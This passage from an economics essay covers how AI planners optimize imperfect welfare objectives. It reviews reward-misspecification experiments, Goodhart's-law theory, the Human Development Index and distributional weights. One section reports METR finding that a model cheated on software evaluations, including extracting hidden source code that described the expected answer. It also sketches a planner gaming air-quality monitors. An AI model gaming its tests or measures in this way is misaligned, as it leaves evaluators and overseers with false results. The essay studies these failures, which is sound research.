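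Real economies may not meet these conditions. The logarithm makes a complete lack of clean air infinitely bad. If welfare were √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ instead, the planner would choose (6, 6, 0), and welfare would be 4.9 compared with a maximum of 6, which is a serious but limited loss.

Gains in one dimension of welfare can also depend on another. Dirty air makes workers ill, and ill workers produce less, so even a planner that optimizes only food and housing has some reason to keep the air clean. A tax planner also controls much less than the planner in the model, because people choose their own working hours. Legislatures and courts usually stop a policy long before it reaches an extreme. These factors make an unlimited loss less likely, but they don't guarantee that the actual loss will be acceptable.

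### Experiments with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how trained programs respond to faulty objectives in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. For each setting they wrote a "true" reward and one or more proxies, with nine proxies in all. They trained programs on the proxies, measured the true reward, and varied how capable the programs were, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks.

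The pandemic setting is the closest to economic policy. It simulates the spread of COVID-19 with data from Austin, Texas. Each day the planner sees test results and tightens, loosens or keeps the social-distancing rules, which have five levels. The true reward includes health, the economy and political cost.

One proxy gave health too little weight, and this did no damage as the networks grew. The other left out political cost, and under it larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were in intensive care. The proxy rewarded them for keeping both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the true reward, which included political cost, dropped suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, because people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of infection. Pan and colleagues classed 6 of the 13 policies in their test set for this proxy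 as problematic.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator and reported median true rewards from five training runs. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Planner | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy, before any optimization | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for departing from the base policy | −10.24 |
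| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 |

Optimizing the incomplete proxy was much worse than not optimizing at all. But whether the larger networks made bad policy is debatable. They controlled the disease with fewer restrictions on average, which some people would call good government. Their policy counts as a failure only because the researchers included political cost in the true reward.

The blood-sugar simulator shows even more clearly that the "true" reward is a choice. Pan and colleagues treated the cost of treatment as the true objective and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. Both times, optimizing the proxy made the true objective worse. This supports the critics' claim that whatever the designer leaves out tends to get worse, but neither experiment can show which objective was right.

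Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as the programs became more capable, and in four of those the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was to keep journeys short. Small neural networks let cars merge onto the motorway, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road, which raised the average speed because most cars were already on the motorway. A government that tested only a weaker planner could approve an objective that fails when a stronger planner uses it.

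Proxies failed more often when they missed or mismeasured a dimension than when they gave dimensions the wrong weights. Four of the five proxies that measured something different or looked at only part of the system failed, compared with one of the four that included everything but weighted it badly. These are too few cases to be sure of the pattern, but we would expect it from the theorem, since leaving a dimension out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

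A high correlation between the proxy and the goal also doesn't ensure that the proxy is safe to optimize. In most of Pan and colleagues' settings the two were positively correlated, even where optimizing the proxy did harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a simple case in which a reward predicts people's approval during training, yet maximizing that reward lowers their approval. The close correlation that Jones and Klenow found between welfare and income per person is therefore weak evidence that a planner could safely maximize income.

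### When stronger optimization does harm

More recent theory tries to say which errors matter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write a proxy as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the error. They model strong optimization by looking only at options whose proxy score exceeds a very high threshold m.

If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, the average value of G among those options is roughly m × a/(a + b), where a is the variance of the goal and b is the variance of the error. With a = 4 and b = 1, about 80% of the measured gain is real, however high the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign". The proxy becomes useless for ranking the top options against each other, but they are all very good.

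The result changes if extreme errors are much more common than extreme successes. In one of their examples, where large errors tend to go with low values of the goal, doubling the threshold cuts the goal's average value to a quarter of what it was. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that if the error has a thick enough tail, then among the top-scoring options, higher scores go with worse outcomes.

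Ordinary survey error in household incomes is probably close to harmless, but a loophole in the measure is more dangerous. If multinational firms move their profits to a country on paper, its GDP can jump while its residents gain almost nothing. A designer should therefore worry less about a proxy's average accuracy than about whether some available policy could make it wildly wrong.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about objectives that score only outcomes. They accept the defenders' point that a designer can fix any particular failure after spotting it. The trouble, they argue, is that a very capable optimizer has too many possible failures for anyone to list in advance. They prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain:

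information ≥ K / p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over the situations the system might face, that the system could bring about any one outcome. In a complex world p is tiny, so the designer has to say what to do in a huge number of contingencies. K is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer.

How worrying this is depends heavily on K. Suppose 1% of outcomes are acceptable, each is achievable with a probability of one in a million, and the system must end up with an acceptable one at least half the time. In the simplest version of Marklund and colleagues' model, the limit is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. They think the real requirement would be astronomically larger because they expect acceptable outcomes to be far rarer. Their main theorem also assumes that you can't learn anything about one outcome's value from another's.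 They relax this by grouping similar outcomes together and argue that the number of groups would still be enormous. But people who dislike 10% unemployment will also dislike 11%, and it is unclear how much this kind of regularity would reduce the requirement.

There is better evidence that capable systems will manipulate the measure itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged that the language models of the time were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but warned that later ones might not be. In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that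 described the expected answer.

| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of scoring rule changed the estimate more than twentyfold, and METR considers none of the figures reliable. The tasks involved programming, and METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how much a model cheats. But an AI planner that searches for policies in a simulated economy also works inside software, and if the simulator has a bug that creates money, a capable planner might find the bug before it finds a good tax schedule.

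### Whether more measures help

The obvious remedy is to measure more. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky, 2020) recommends using several metrics together with qualitative accounts from the people affected. The example with food, housing and clean air gives this some support. If the planner's score gives clean air only a tenth of its true weight, the planner chooses about (5.7, 5.7, 0.6) and welfare is 2.93, which is far better than an unlimited loss but still below the initial 3.47. About a fifth of the true weight would leave society slightly better off than at the start. Defenders of a single function can fairly say that a rough guess at a missing weight removes most of the danger.

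But the planner responds to measured air quality, which may differ from actual air quality. Suppose the planner can also pay to move air monitors into parks, and each unit spent on this raises measured air quality twice as much as a unit spent on cleaning. If all three measures have their correct weights, the planner spends 4 units on food, 4 on housing, 4 on moving monitors and nothing on cleaning the air. Measured air quality is 8, twice what it would be if the planner spent those last 4 units on cleaning, and true welfare again falls without limit. If moving monitors were only half as effective as cleaning, the planner would spend the 4 units on cleaning instead. An extra metric helps when the cheapest way to raise it is to improve what it is meant to measure.

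Using several measures of the same thing can also help if their errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel out. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest this but leave open how best to combine the measures. Combining them would not help if they all omitted the same factor. GDP, household income and retail sales all exclude leisure, so a planner that maximized their average would ignore it too.

The qualitative accounts that Thomas and Uminsky recommend are harder to game in this way, because the planner isn't trained to maximize them. If a resident complains about smoke while the monitors show clean air, an inspector has a reason to check where the monitors are. The accounts only help if they stay outside the score and somebody has the power to act on them.

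### Limits, uncertainty and revision

A designer who cannot find a good weight can restrict the planner instead. The table compares several restrictions, all starting from (2, 2, 8), where welfare is 3.47. The planner still scores only food and housing.

| Restriction | Food, housing, clean air | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clean air approaches 0 | Falls without limit |
| Clean air may not fall below 2 | 5, 5, 2 | 3.91 |
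| Clean air may not change | 2, 2, 8 | 3.47 |
| No dimension may move more than 2 from its starting level | 3, 3, 6 | 3.99 |

Setting a minimum level works well and requires less precision than choosing a weight, but it protects only the dimensions the designer remembered to include. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that using constraints moves the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints.

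Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider freezing every dimension that the score omits. Increases in the planner's score are then real gains in welfare. But freezing preserves any imbalance that existed at the start, and the planner has to identify a dimension before it can freeze it.

A general limit on change is attractive when the designer doesn't know what the measure is missing, because it covers dimensions that nobody listed. Like the limit in Social Environment Design, it has to be measured from a fixed starting point, since measuring from last year's level would only delay the disaster.

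Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic results suggest that limits on policy change help only modestly. Their penalty for departing from the base policy prevented the collapse and closed about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and a planner trained on the true reward. This is a favourable estimate because they reported the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a real designer could not observe.

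What the penalty applies to also matters. The −10.24 came from penalizing unfamiliar situations, such as unusual combinations of infections and restrictions. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalized unfamiliar actions instead, the best result was −12.20, almost the same as the base policy. A small change in a planner's actions can lead to a very different situation over time. For taxes, this suggests limiting changes in incomes, prices and hours as well as in tax rates.

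Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call "Goldilocks' law". Under mild conditions, some amount of optimization is better than none, even when the objective contains very little information. The theorem shows that this amount exists but gives no method for finding it. In the example with clean air, the planner should stop at (4, 4, 4), but its score is still rising there.

Designers could also make the planner uncertain about its objective. Pan and colleagues suggest training against a range of possible rewards. If a planner assigns a 10% probability to clean air mattering as much as food, and maximizes expected welfare, it behaves exactly as if clean air had a tenth of its true weight. Welfare is again 2.93. Uncertainty therefore protects a dimension only if the planner assigns some probability to that dimension mattering, and the protection may be weak if the probability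 is low.

Periodic revision has the strongest theoretical support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can rewrite the score or switch the planner off. At each review, the person should include in the score the dimensions where another unit of resources would add the most welfare. At (2, 2, 8) these are food and housing. At (4, 4, 4) another unit would add the same welfare in all three dimensions, so the person should stop the planner. They prove that this procedure improves welfare if the planner wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. Without some assumption of this kind, the best worst-case strategy is to switch the planner off immediately.

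Combining revision with freezing works even better. At each review, the person scores only the dimensions that need resources most and least, and the planner holds everything else constant. Starting from (2, 4, 6), the planner keeps housing at 4, moves 2 units from clean air to food, and reaches the best division in one step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this always leads to the best possible outcome in their model.

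Governments would find these conditions difficult to meet. Reviews have to be frequent enough to catch mistakes, but a tax reform can take years to show its effects, and dirty air may damage people's health decades later. A reviewer could also miss the harm for the same reason the designer left it out of the measure. Pan and colleagues tried to automate part of the review with programs that flag policies unlike a trusted one, but every program they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. Even with perfect data, a reviewer must judge each time how much another unit of clean air is worth compared with another unit of food.

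## Where the weights between people and dimensions come from

A reviewer may have to decide how much food another unit of clean air is worth. Designers and governments have inferred such exchange rates from past policy, derived them from estimates of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and asked people about them in surveys. Some have adopted a formula without working out the exchange rates it implies.

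### A pandemic planner fitted to past policy

Some of the AI Economist's designers later applied their method to COVID-19. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, simulated the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., each of which chose how strict its restrictions should be. A federal planner chose how much to pay every resident, from nothing to $55 a day. The states and the federal planner each maximized a score of the form

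welfare = α × H + (1 − α) × E

H is a health index based on deaths, E is an economic index based on output, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Leaving everything open gives H = 0 and E = 1, and closing as much as possible gives H = 1 and E = 0.

Because of this scaling, α alone doesn't determine what a life is worth to the planner. Suppose full closure would save a million lives and cost $4 trillion in output. If α = 0.5 and the economic index rises linearly with output, the planner gives up $4 million to prevent one death. If better data showed that closure saves only half a million lives, the same α would mean $8 million per death. The actual economic index is curved. Before scaling, it equals 2 − 1/x, where x is output as a share of its normal level, so a fall from 60% to 50% of normal counts three times as much as a fall from 100% to 90%.

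Trott and colleagues chose α so that actual policy would be the best available. They ran the simulation with everything open, with everything closed, and with the restrictions that states actually imposed. They then drew a curve of the form E = (1 − H)^x through the three results, where H is the health index and E is the economic index, and treated it as the Pareto front. If actual policy gave H = 0.5 and E = 0.8, x would be 0.32, and a small gain in H from that point would lower E by 0.52 times as much. The policy would then be best only for a planner that values health 0.52 times as much as the economy, which means α = 0.34.

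This method assumes that governments wanted to maximize a weighted sum of these two indices, that they knew what their policies would do, and that they could not have done better on one index without doing worse on the other. If actual policy had given H = 0.5 and E = 0.4, the curve would have bent inwards and no α would have made that policy best, because a weighted sum never selects a point where the curve bends inwards. The federal α is even harder to interpret because Trott and colleagues appear to have inferred it from restrictions that the states chose.

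With the fitted values of α, the learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7% over actual policy in the simulation. Under these policies, states imposed stricter rules at the start and relaxed them sooner, which led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. But if a planner could improve on actual policy this much, then actual policy was not on the Pareto front, and the α that Trott and colleagues inferred from it may not describe what anyone wanted.

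The learned policies also paid out only $35 billion in subsidies on average, compared with $630 billion in reality. The federal objective gives no separate credit for supporting people who have lost their jobs, and the simulation treats everyone in a state alike. Subsidies help the federal planner only by making states more willing to accept strict rules. The $35 billion is roughly what it took to get states to accept them, so it is poor evidence of how much support households needed or that the US overspent.

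Trott and colleagues then multiplied the federal ratio α/(1 − α) by four, which would move α from 0.34 to 0.67 in the example above. Average subsidies rose to $4.4 trillion, more than 125 times as much as before and about a fifth of a year's US output. The way the federal planner counts money helps explain the jump. Its measure of output includes the subsidies that states receive and then subtracts c dollars for each dollar paid, where c is the cost of borrowing that dollar. If c is 1.1, a dollar of subsidy lowers the measure by only ten cents, so once health matters enough, subsidies are a cheap way to get states to adopt stricter rules.

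The researchers also tested how the learned policies would perform if the data had overstated how much restrictions slow the virus, among other factual errors, and the policies still beat actual policy in most cases. Such tests cannot show which α is right. Trott and colleagues do not endorse using their policies and say that a real application should begin by defining social welfare instead of inferring it afterwards. Policy portfolios like those of Kim and colleagues could at least show a government how much the best policy depends on α.

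### The price of a year of life in the Human Development Index

The UN Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person. It takes the geometric mean of three indices:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

health = (L − 20) / (85 − 20)

income = ln(Y / 100) / ln(75,000 / 100)

L is life expectancy and Y is gross national income (GNI) per person in dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. The bounds, 20 and 85 years for L and $100 and $75,000 for Y, date from 2014 and were still used in the 2025 edition. The three indices count equally, so the HDI appears to avoid hard choices about weights.

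But anyone can work out the exchange rate between income and life. Since the HDI is built from a product, it stays the same when a small percentage gain in one index offsets an equal percentage loss in another. One more year of life raises the health index by a fraction 1/(L − 20), and one more dollar raises the income index by a fraction 1/(Y × ln(Y/100)). Dividing the first by the second gives the annual income per person that a country could give up for an extra year of life expectancy and keep the same score:

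value of a year = Y × ln(Y / 100) / (L − 20)

In a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, a year of life is worth about $58. At $50,000 and 80 years, it is worth about $5,180, or about 90 times as much. Part of the gap exists because richer people can pay more for anything, but the poor country's figure is also a smaller share of its income, 5.8% compared with 10.4%.

Until 2010 the HDI was a plain average of the three indices, with bounds of 25 and 85 years for life expectancy and $100 and $40,000 for income. Under that formula, an extra year of life expectancy was worth about 10% of income in every country.

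| Income and life expectancy | Value of a year, old formula | Value of a year, current formula |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000, 60 years | $100 | $58 |
| $10,000, 70 years | $999 | $921 |
| $40,000, 80 years | $3,994 | $3,994 |

In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2012) objects that the new formula greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries compared with rich ones, and that most users would not notice. The first edition of the new formula had a lower income bound of $163, so the implied value of an extra year of life was close to zero in a country with income barely above that. In Zimbabwe, where income was $176, it was about 50 cents.

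Ravallion also thought the HDI valued schooling far too highly, at many times its economic return. The current education index averages two ratios: the years of schooling adults have received, divided by 15, and the years children can expect, divided by 18. Suppose the poor country in the table has an education index of 0.4. One more year on both measures is then worth about $350, or 35% of income, while economists often estimate that a year of school raises earnings by around 10%. Schooling may be valuable for other reasons, but the HDI's designers would need to argue that those reasons justify the difference.

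In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) reports that Francisco Rodríguez, one of the team behind the new formula, defended it by arguing that monetary trade-offs are irrelevant to the HDI and that calculating them is even incorrect. Ravallion found this puzzling because Rodríguez also criticized the old formula for its constant trade-offs. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) argues that people cannot properly assess or use any composite index unless they know its trade-offs.

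Other replies looked for a better formula. Ravallion preferred a family of indices from Satya Chakravarty, which apply a flattening curve to each component and add up the results. *A reconsideration of the tradeoffs in the new human development index* drops the old HDI's assumption that one component can perfectly replace another, and arrives at an index that ranks countries exactly as Chakravarty's does. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. It traces each fault to an axiom and proposes an index that uses neither.

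Rodríguez's defence has some force for a number that journalists use to compare countries, but it fails for an optimizer, which would act on trade-offs between income and life expectancy that nobody chose deliberately. A planner that maximized the HDI in the country with an income of $1,000 would accept a policy that cut life expectancy from 60 to 59 if it raised income by a little over 6%. Above $75,000 the income index stops rising, so the planner would give up any amount of income beyond that level for one more day of life expectancy.

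### Weights in government appraisal

Some governments state their weights openly. When British officials appraise a spending proposal, they may count a pound for a poorer group more than a pound for a richer one. The UK government sets the weight at

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. A household at half the median has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.5, and a household at twice the median has a weight of about 0.4. Suppose a policy costs a household at twice the median £100 and gives a household at half the median £60. Without weights, society loses £40. With them, the policy is worth 60 × 2.46 − 100 × 0.41, a gain of about £107. Officials who apply the weights must show both figures.

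The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when income rises by 1%. It has the same meaning as η in the tax simulations. The exponent reflects only how much people benefit from extra money and gives no extra priority to those who are badly off, so a prioritarian would want weights that fall more steeply as income rises.

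The British government does not use one value consistently. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes an elasticity of 1.0 when it compares costs and benefits in different years, though it lists estimates of 1.3 by Richard Layard and colleagues and 1.5 by Ben Groom and David Maddison. The elasticity affects these comparisons because people in the future are likely to be richer, which makes a pound worth less to them. With the Treasury's usual assumptions, a value of 1.0 gives a discount rate of 3.5%, and £1 million in 30 years' time is worth £356,000 today. A value of 1.3 would raise the rate to 4.1% and lower the present value to £300,000. It is hard to see why the value of an extra pound should fall faster with income when comparing rich and poor households today than when comparing today's households with future ones. The UK government's *Technical Annexes Green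 Book Discount Rate Review* has a section on choosing the elasticity.

The United States briefly adopted similar weights. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations. According to *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025), the revision let agencies use weights based on the marginal utility of income. The circular suggested an elasticity of 1.4. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* notes that the final version kept the draft's recommendations on weighting after public comment.

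On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the office's director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). The director also replaced the 2023 edition of a companion guide for federal programmes with the 1992 edition (Vought, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). Some outside researchers still want the weights. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could apply them and that they correct a bias against people on low incomes.

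The table shows the weight each of these elasticities would give to a household at half the median income, if the median household has a weight of 1.

| Where the elasticity comes from | Elasticity | Weight at half the median |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up money without weights | 0 | 1.00 |
| η in the AI Economist | 0.23 | 1.17 |
| UK guidance on discounting | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| UK distributional weights | 1.3 | 2.46 |
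| 2023 Circular A-4 | 1.4 | 2.64 |
| Groom and Maddison | 1.5 | 2.83 |

Adding up dollars without weights is also a choice about how to weight people, since it treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Defenders of this approach usually reply that regulators should make the economy as large as possible and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. This is a reasonable division of labour for an agency that sets safety standards, but a planner that designs the tax system is responsible for redistribution itself.

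Better evidence could narrow the range of elasticities, but some judgement would remain. Layard and colleagues estimated theirs from surveys of happiness and life satisfaction, so their estimate relies on the assumption that the steps on the survey scale are equal, as the wellbeing-adjusted life-year does.

### Reading weights from past decisions

The pandemic study inferred a weight from what governments had done, and economists often do the same with taxes. The Saez formula finds the best tax rate for given welfare weights, so it can also run backwards to find the weights that would make an existing rate the best one. For the top bracket this gives

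G = 1 − τ × a × e / (1 − τ)

where τ is the top tax rate, G is the welfare weight on top earners, a describes the shape of the income distribution, and e is the elasticity of their income. Take a top rate of 40% and a = 2.

| Elasticity of income | Implied weight on top earners |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.87 | −0.16 |

The same tax rate can therefore imply that a dollar for top earners is worth 67 cents to society, or nothing, depending on how strongly they respond to taxes. The last row uses the AI Economist's regression estimate and implies that society would pay to make the rich poorer. More likely, legislators had a different elasticity in mind or weren't maximizing anything of this kind.

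Nathaniel Hendren's *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020) gives such weights a use that does not depend on what legislators wanted. Suppose a $1 tax cut for high earners costs the government only 65 cents, because they respond by earning more and paying tax on it, while giving low earners $1 costs $1.10. By taking $1 from low earners through the tax system, the government could then give high earners $1.69. A regulation that takes $1 from low earners should therefore have to give high earners more than $1.69, since changing taxes could give them that much for the same loss to low earners. Using US tax data, Hendren estimated that gains to the poor should count about 1.5 to 2 times as much as gains to the rich. The UK formula is much steeper, counting a pound six times as much at half the median as at twice the median.

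These weights could guide an AI system that designs regulations within an existing tax system. Using them to design taxes would be circular, because they come from the tax schedule that the AI is supposed to improve.

Inferring weights from a benefit programme requires an estimate of how much each household gains. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) studied Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families and encouraged them to send children to school and health checks. They used machine learning to estimate how the programme's effects varied between households, then looked for the weights on people and outcomes that best explained which households were given priority.

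The implied welfare weights depend on how much each group benefits as well as on the priority it receives. Suppose a programme gives indigenous households a priority score of 50 and other households a score of 45, which suggests that it favours indigenous households. If indigenous households gain 60 units each and other households gain 40, a unit of benefit counts for 50/60 = 0.83 in the first group and 45/40 = 1.13 in the second. Björkegren and colleagues found this pattern in Progresa, which gave priority to indigenous households, but those households also benefited more, and the implied welfare weight on them was lower than for others.

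This is a useful way to audit a policy, because officials may not realize what their rule implies. It is weaker evidence of what officials valued. Progresa's designers wrote the rule without these estimates, and a designer who misjudges the benefits will appear to have unusual values.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a program could learn about a policy maker's welfare function from past judgements, assuming that the function is a power mean. The program receives lists of people's utilities, with either the policy maker's welfare score for each list or a judgement of which of two lists is better.

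The earlier example with two people shows how comparisons narrow down p. Policies A, B and C gave utilities of (4, 36), (12, 20) and (14, 14). A minister who prefers B to A must have a p below about 0.45, and one who also prefers B to C must have a p above about −3.5. If the same minister prefers (5, 40) to (10, 10), p must be above about −0.7, so three answers narrow the range to roughly −0.7 to 0.45. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of examples a program needs grows at a manageable (polynomial) rate, even if some judgements contain errors.

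The method finds the best-fitting power mean even if the policy maker's preferences don't follow one. No value of p fits a minister who prefers both A and C to B, because preferring A requires a high p and preferring C requires a low one. The minister might be confused, or might care about something other than utilities, such as whether Person 1 is poor through bad luck. A learning program that expects noisy answers could treat such a principled judgement as an error.

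Weights inferred from past decisions, even perfectly, reflect the values of the officials who made those decisions. If those officials neglected a group because it rarely voted, a planner trained on their choices will neglect it too, and more consistently.

### Asking people what matters to them

Researchers can estimate the weights between dimensions by surveying the public. For *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues compiled a long list of aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics. They asked roughly 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that offered different amounts of these aspects, such as slightly better health or slightly more free time. If people are on average indifferent between one extra point of health and two extra points of free time, health gets twice the weight of free time.

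Aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom had high weights, as did happiness and life satisfaction. A measure based on happiness alone would therefore leave out things that people say they would give up some happiness to have. The results support using several dimensions, and they also supply weights that a designer could use to combine those dimensions in a single welfare function.

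The weights apply to small changes from people's present situation, so a planner that makes large changes would have to ask people again. Aspects can also overlap, and a list that includes both "health" and "freedom from pain" may count the same benefit twice. People also use rating scales differently, so in later work Benjamin and co-authors asked all respondents to rate the same things and used the answers to estimate how each person uses the scale.

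Averaging the answers can also produce a weight that nobody holds, as when half the population cares a great deal about health and the other half cares little.

### Equivalent income

The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposes a measure, equivalent income, that weighs health against income according to each person's own preferences. It uses a reference level of health, usually full health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, together with full health, they would find as good as their actual income and health. It equals their actual income minus the most they would pay to be fully healthy.

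In the invented example below, Maya and Tom have the same back pain. Maya loves to climb and would give up a lot to be rid of the pain, while Tom spends his free time reading and would give up little.

| | Income | Would pay for full health | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | £30,000 | £12,000 | £18,000 |
| Tom | £20,000 | £1,000 | £19,000 |

Tom has the lower income, but Maya has a slightly lower equivalent income, so a planner that uses equivalent income and gives priority to the worst off would help her first. A planner that used average preferences would help Tom first, even though he barely minds the pain. Maya would pay 40% of her income and Tom 5%, for an average of 22.5%. Applying that rate to both gives adjusted incomes of £23,250 for Maya and £15,500 for Tom.

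Equivalent income does not depend on how cheerful people are. If a sunny temperament adds the same amount to Tom's happiness whether or not he is in pain, it does not change what he would pay for a cure. The measure therefore avoids one of Sen's objections to utility, but not his worry about people who expect little. Someone who has lived with an illness for decades may have adapted to it and be willing to pay almost nothing for a cure, and the planner would then treat them as nearly healthy.

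The reference level also matters. If the reference were a painful back, neither Maya nor Tom would need compensation to reach it. Their equivalent incomes would be their actual incomes, and Tom would again be worse off. Fleurbaey has a good argument for choosing full health. If two people are healthy and earn the same, it seems wrong to call one worse off just because they would suffer more from an illness that neither has. The right reference is less clear for other dimensions, such as leisure, that have no obvious ideal amount.

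Equivalent income requires far more data than Jones and Klenow's measure, which applies the same preferences to everyone. The planner needs to know how much income each person, or at least each kind of person, would give up for improvements in the other dimensions.

### When equality in every dimension makes everyone worse off

Someone who cares about several dimensions might prefer to reduce inequality in each one separately, without setting exchange rates between them. For example, a planner could try to lower one Gini index for income and another for health. This approach causes problems when people have different preferences.

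Suppose two people share 12 units of food and 12 of housing. Person 1 mostly wants food and ranks bundles by 3 × food + housing. Person 2 mostly wants housing and ranks them by food + 3 × housing. If the planner gives each person 6 units of each good, each scores 24. If Person 1 gets 9 units of food and 3 of housing, and Person 2 gets 3 of food and 9 of housing, each scores 30. Both prefer the unequal division, but a planner that required equal amounts of each good would reject it.

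An egalitarian could accept that division and adopt a much weaker rule. Under this rule, if one person has more of every good than another, transferring a little from the first to the second must not make things worse. Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy (2003), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Egalitarian*, proved that even this rule can conflict with unanimous preferences as soon as two people have different tastes. The same two people illustrate the conflict in four situations where the economy produces different amounts of food and housing.

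| Situation | Person 1's food, housing | Person 2's food, housing | Person 1's score | Person 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 13 | 3, 12 | 43 | 39 |
| B | 9, 13 | 4, 12 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 12, 4 | 13, 9 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 12, 5 | 13, 8 | 41 | 37 |

In A, Person 1 has more of both goods. Moving one unit of food to Person 2 gives B, so the rule ranks B at least as high as A. Both people are indifferent between B and C, so the planner must rank them equally. In C, Person 2 has more of both goods, and moving one unit of housing to Person 1 gives D, so D ranks at least as high as C. The planner must then rank D at least as high as A. But both people score higher in A than in D, so both prefer A. The scores describe only how each person ranks their own bundles, and no step requires comparing one person's score with the other's.

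A designer can avoid this problem by falsely assuming that everyone has the same tastes, or by overriding what people want. Defenders of the capability approach might override preferences about basic schooling, for instance, if people undervalue it because they never had the chance to benefit from it. That argument seems much weaker when informed adults want different amounts of housing.

Fleurbaey prefers to compare people's equivalent incomes rather than compare them good by good. In this example, the planner can fix housing at 10 units and work out how much food each person would need, with that housing, to find the bundle as good as what they have. In A, Person 1 would need 11 units and Person 2 would need 9, so Person 2 is worse off. In B and C, the amounts are 10 and 10, and in D they are 10.3 and 7. A planner that raises the lower amount approves the first transfer and rejects the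 second, and it never prefers D to A.

If the planner fixes housing at 5 units instead, Person 1 is the worse-off person in all four situations, so the planner rejects the first transfer and approves the second. It still ranks A above D, as both people do, but the choice of reference has changed which person it tries to help.

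## Whether fairness can be reduced to welfare

Equivalent income, like every measure in the previous section, is meant to measure how well off each person is. People may object to a tax on other grounds, such as that it violates someone's rights, that a hard worker deserves to keep more than someone who got lucky, or that two people who earn the same should pay the same. Welfarists care about these principles only as far as following them leaves somebody better off, while their opponents think fairness matters in its own right.

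### A tax on height

Tall people earn more than short people on average. In *The Optimal Taxation of Height*, Mankiw and Weinzierl (2010) calculated which US taxes would maximize total utility if the government could base them on height as well as income. Under those taxes, a tall person who earns $50,000 would pay about $4,500 more than a short person who earns the same.

As in the AI Economist, the planner taxes income because it cannot observe people's ability to earn. Height is correlated with this ability, and adults cannot change their height to avoid tax. The planner can therefore move money from tall to short people without reducing what anyone keeps from an extra hour of work.

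The table shows the results from the 2009 version of the paper, which used data on 1,738 white American men in their thirties. A negative tax means the group receives money on average.

| Height | Average hourly wage | Net tax if the planner ignores height | Net tax if the planner uses height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 inches | $14.84 | −5.7% of income | −13.4% of income |
| 70 to 72 inches | $16.74 | 1.6% | 3.8% |
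| Over 72 inches | $17.28 | 3.2% | 7.1% |

The gain in welfare is worth 0.19% of national income, or about $24 billion in 2008. Mankiw and Weinzierl acknowledge that the tax is imprecise, since it takes money from some badly paid tall men and gives money to some well-paid short ones.

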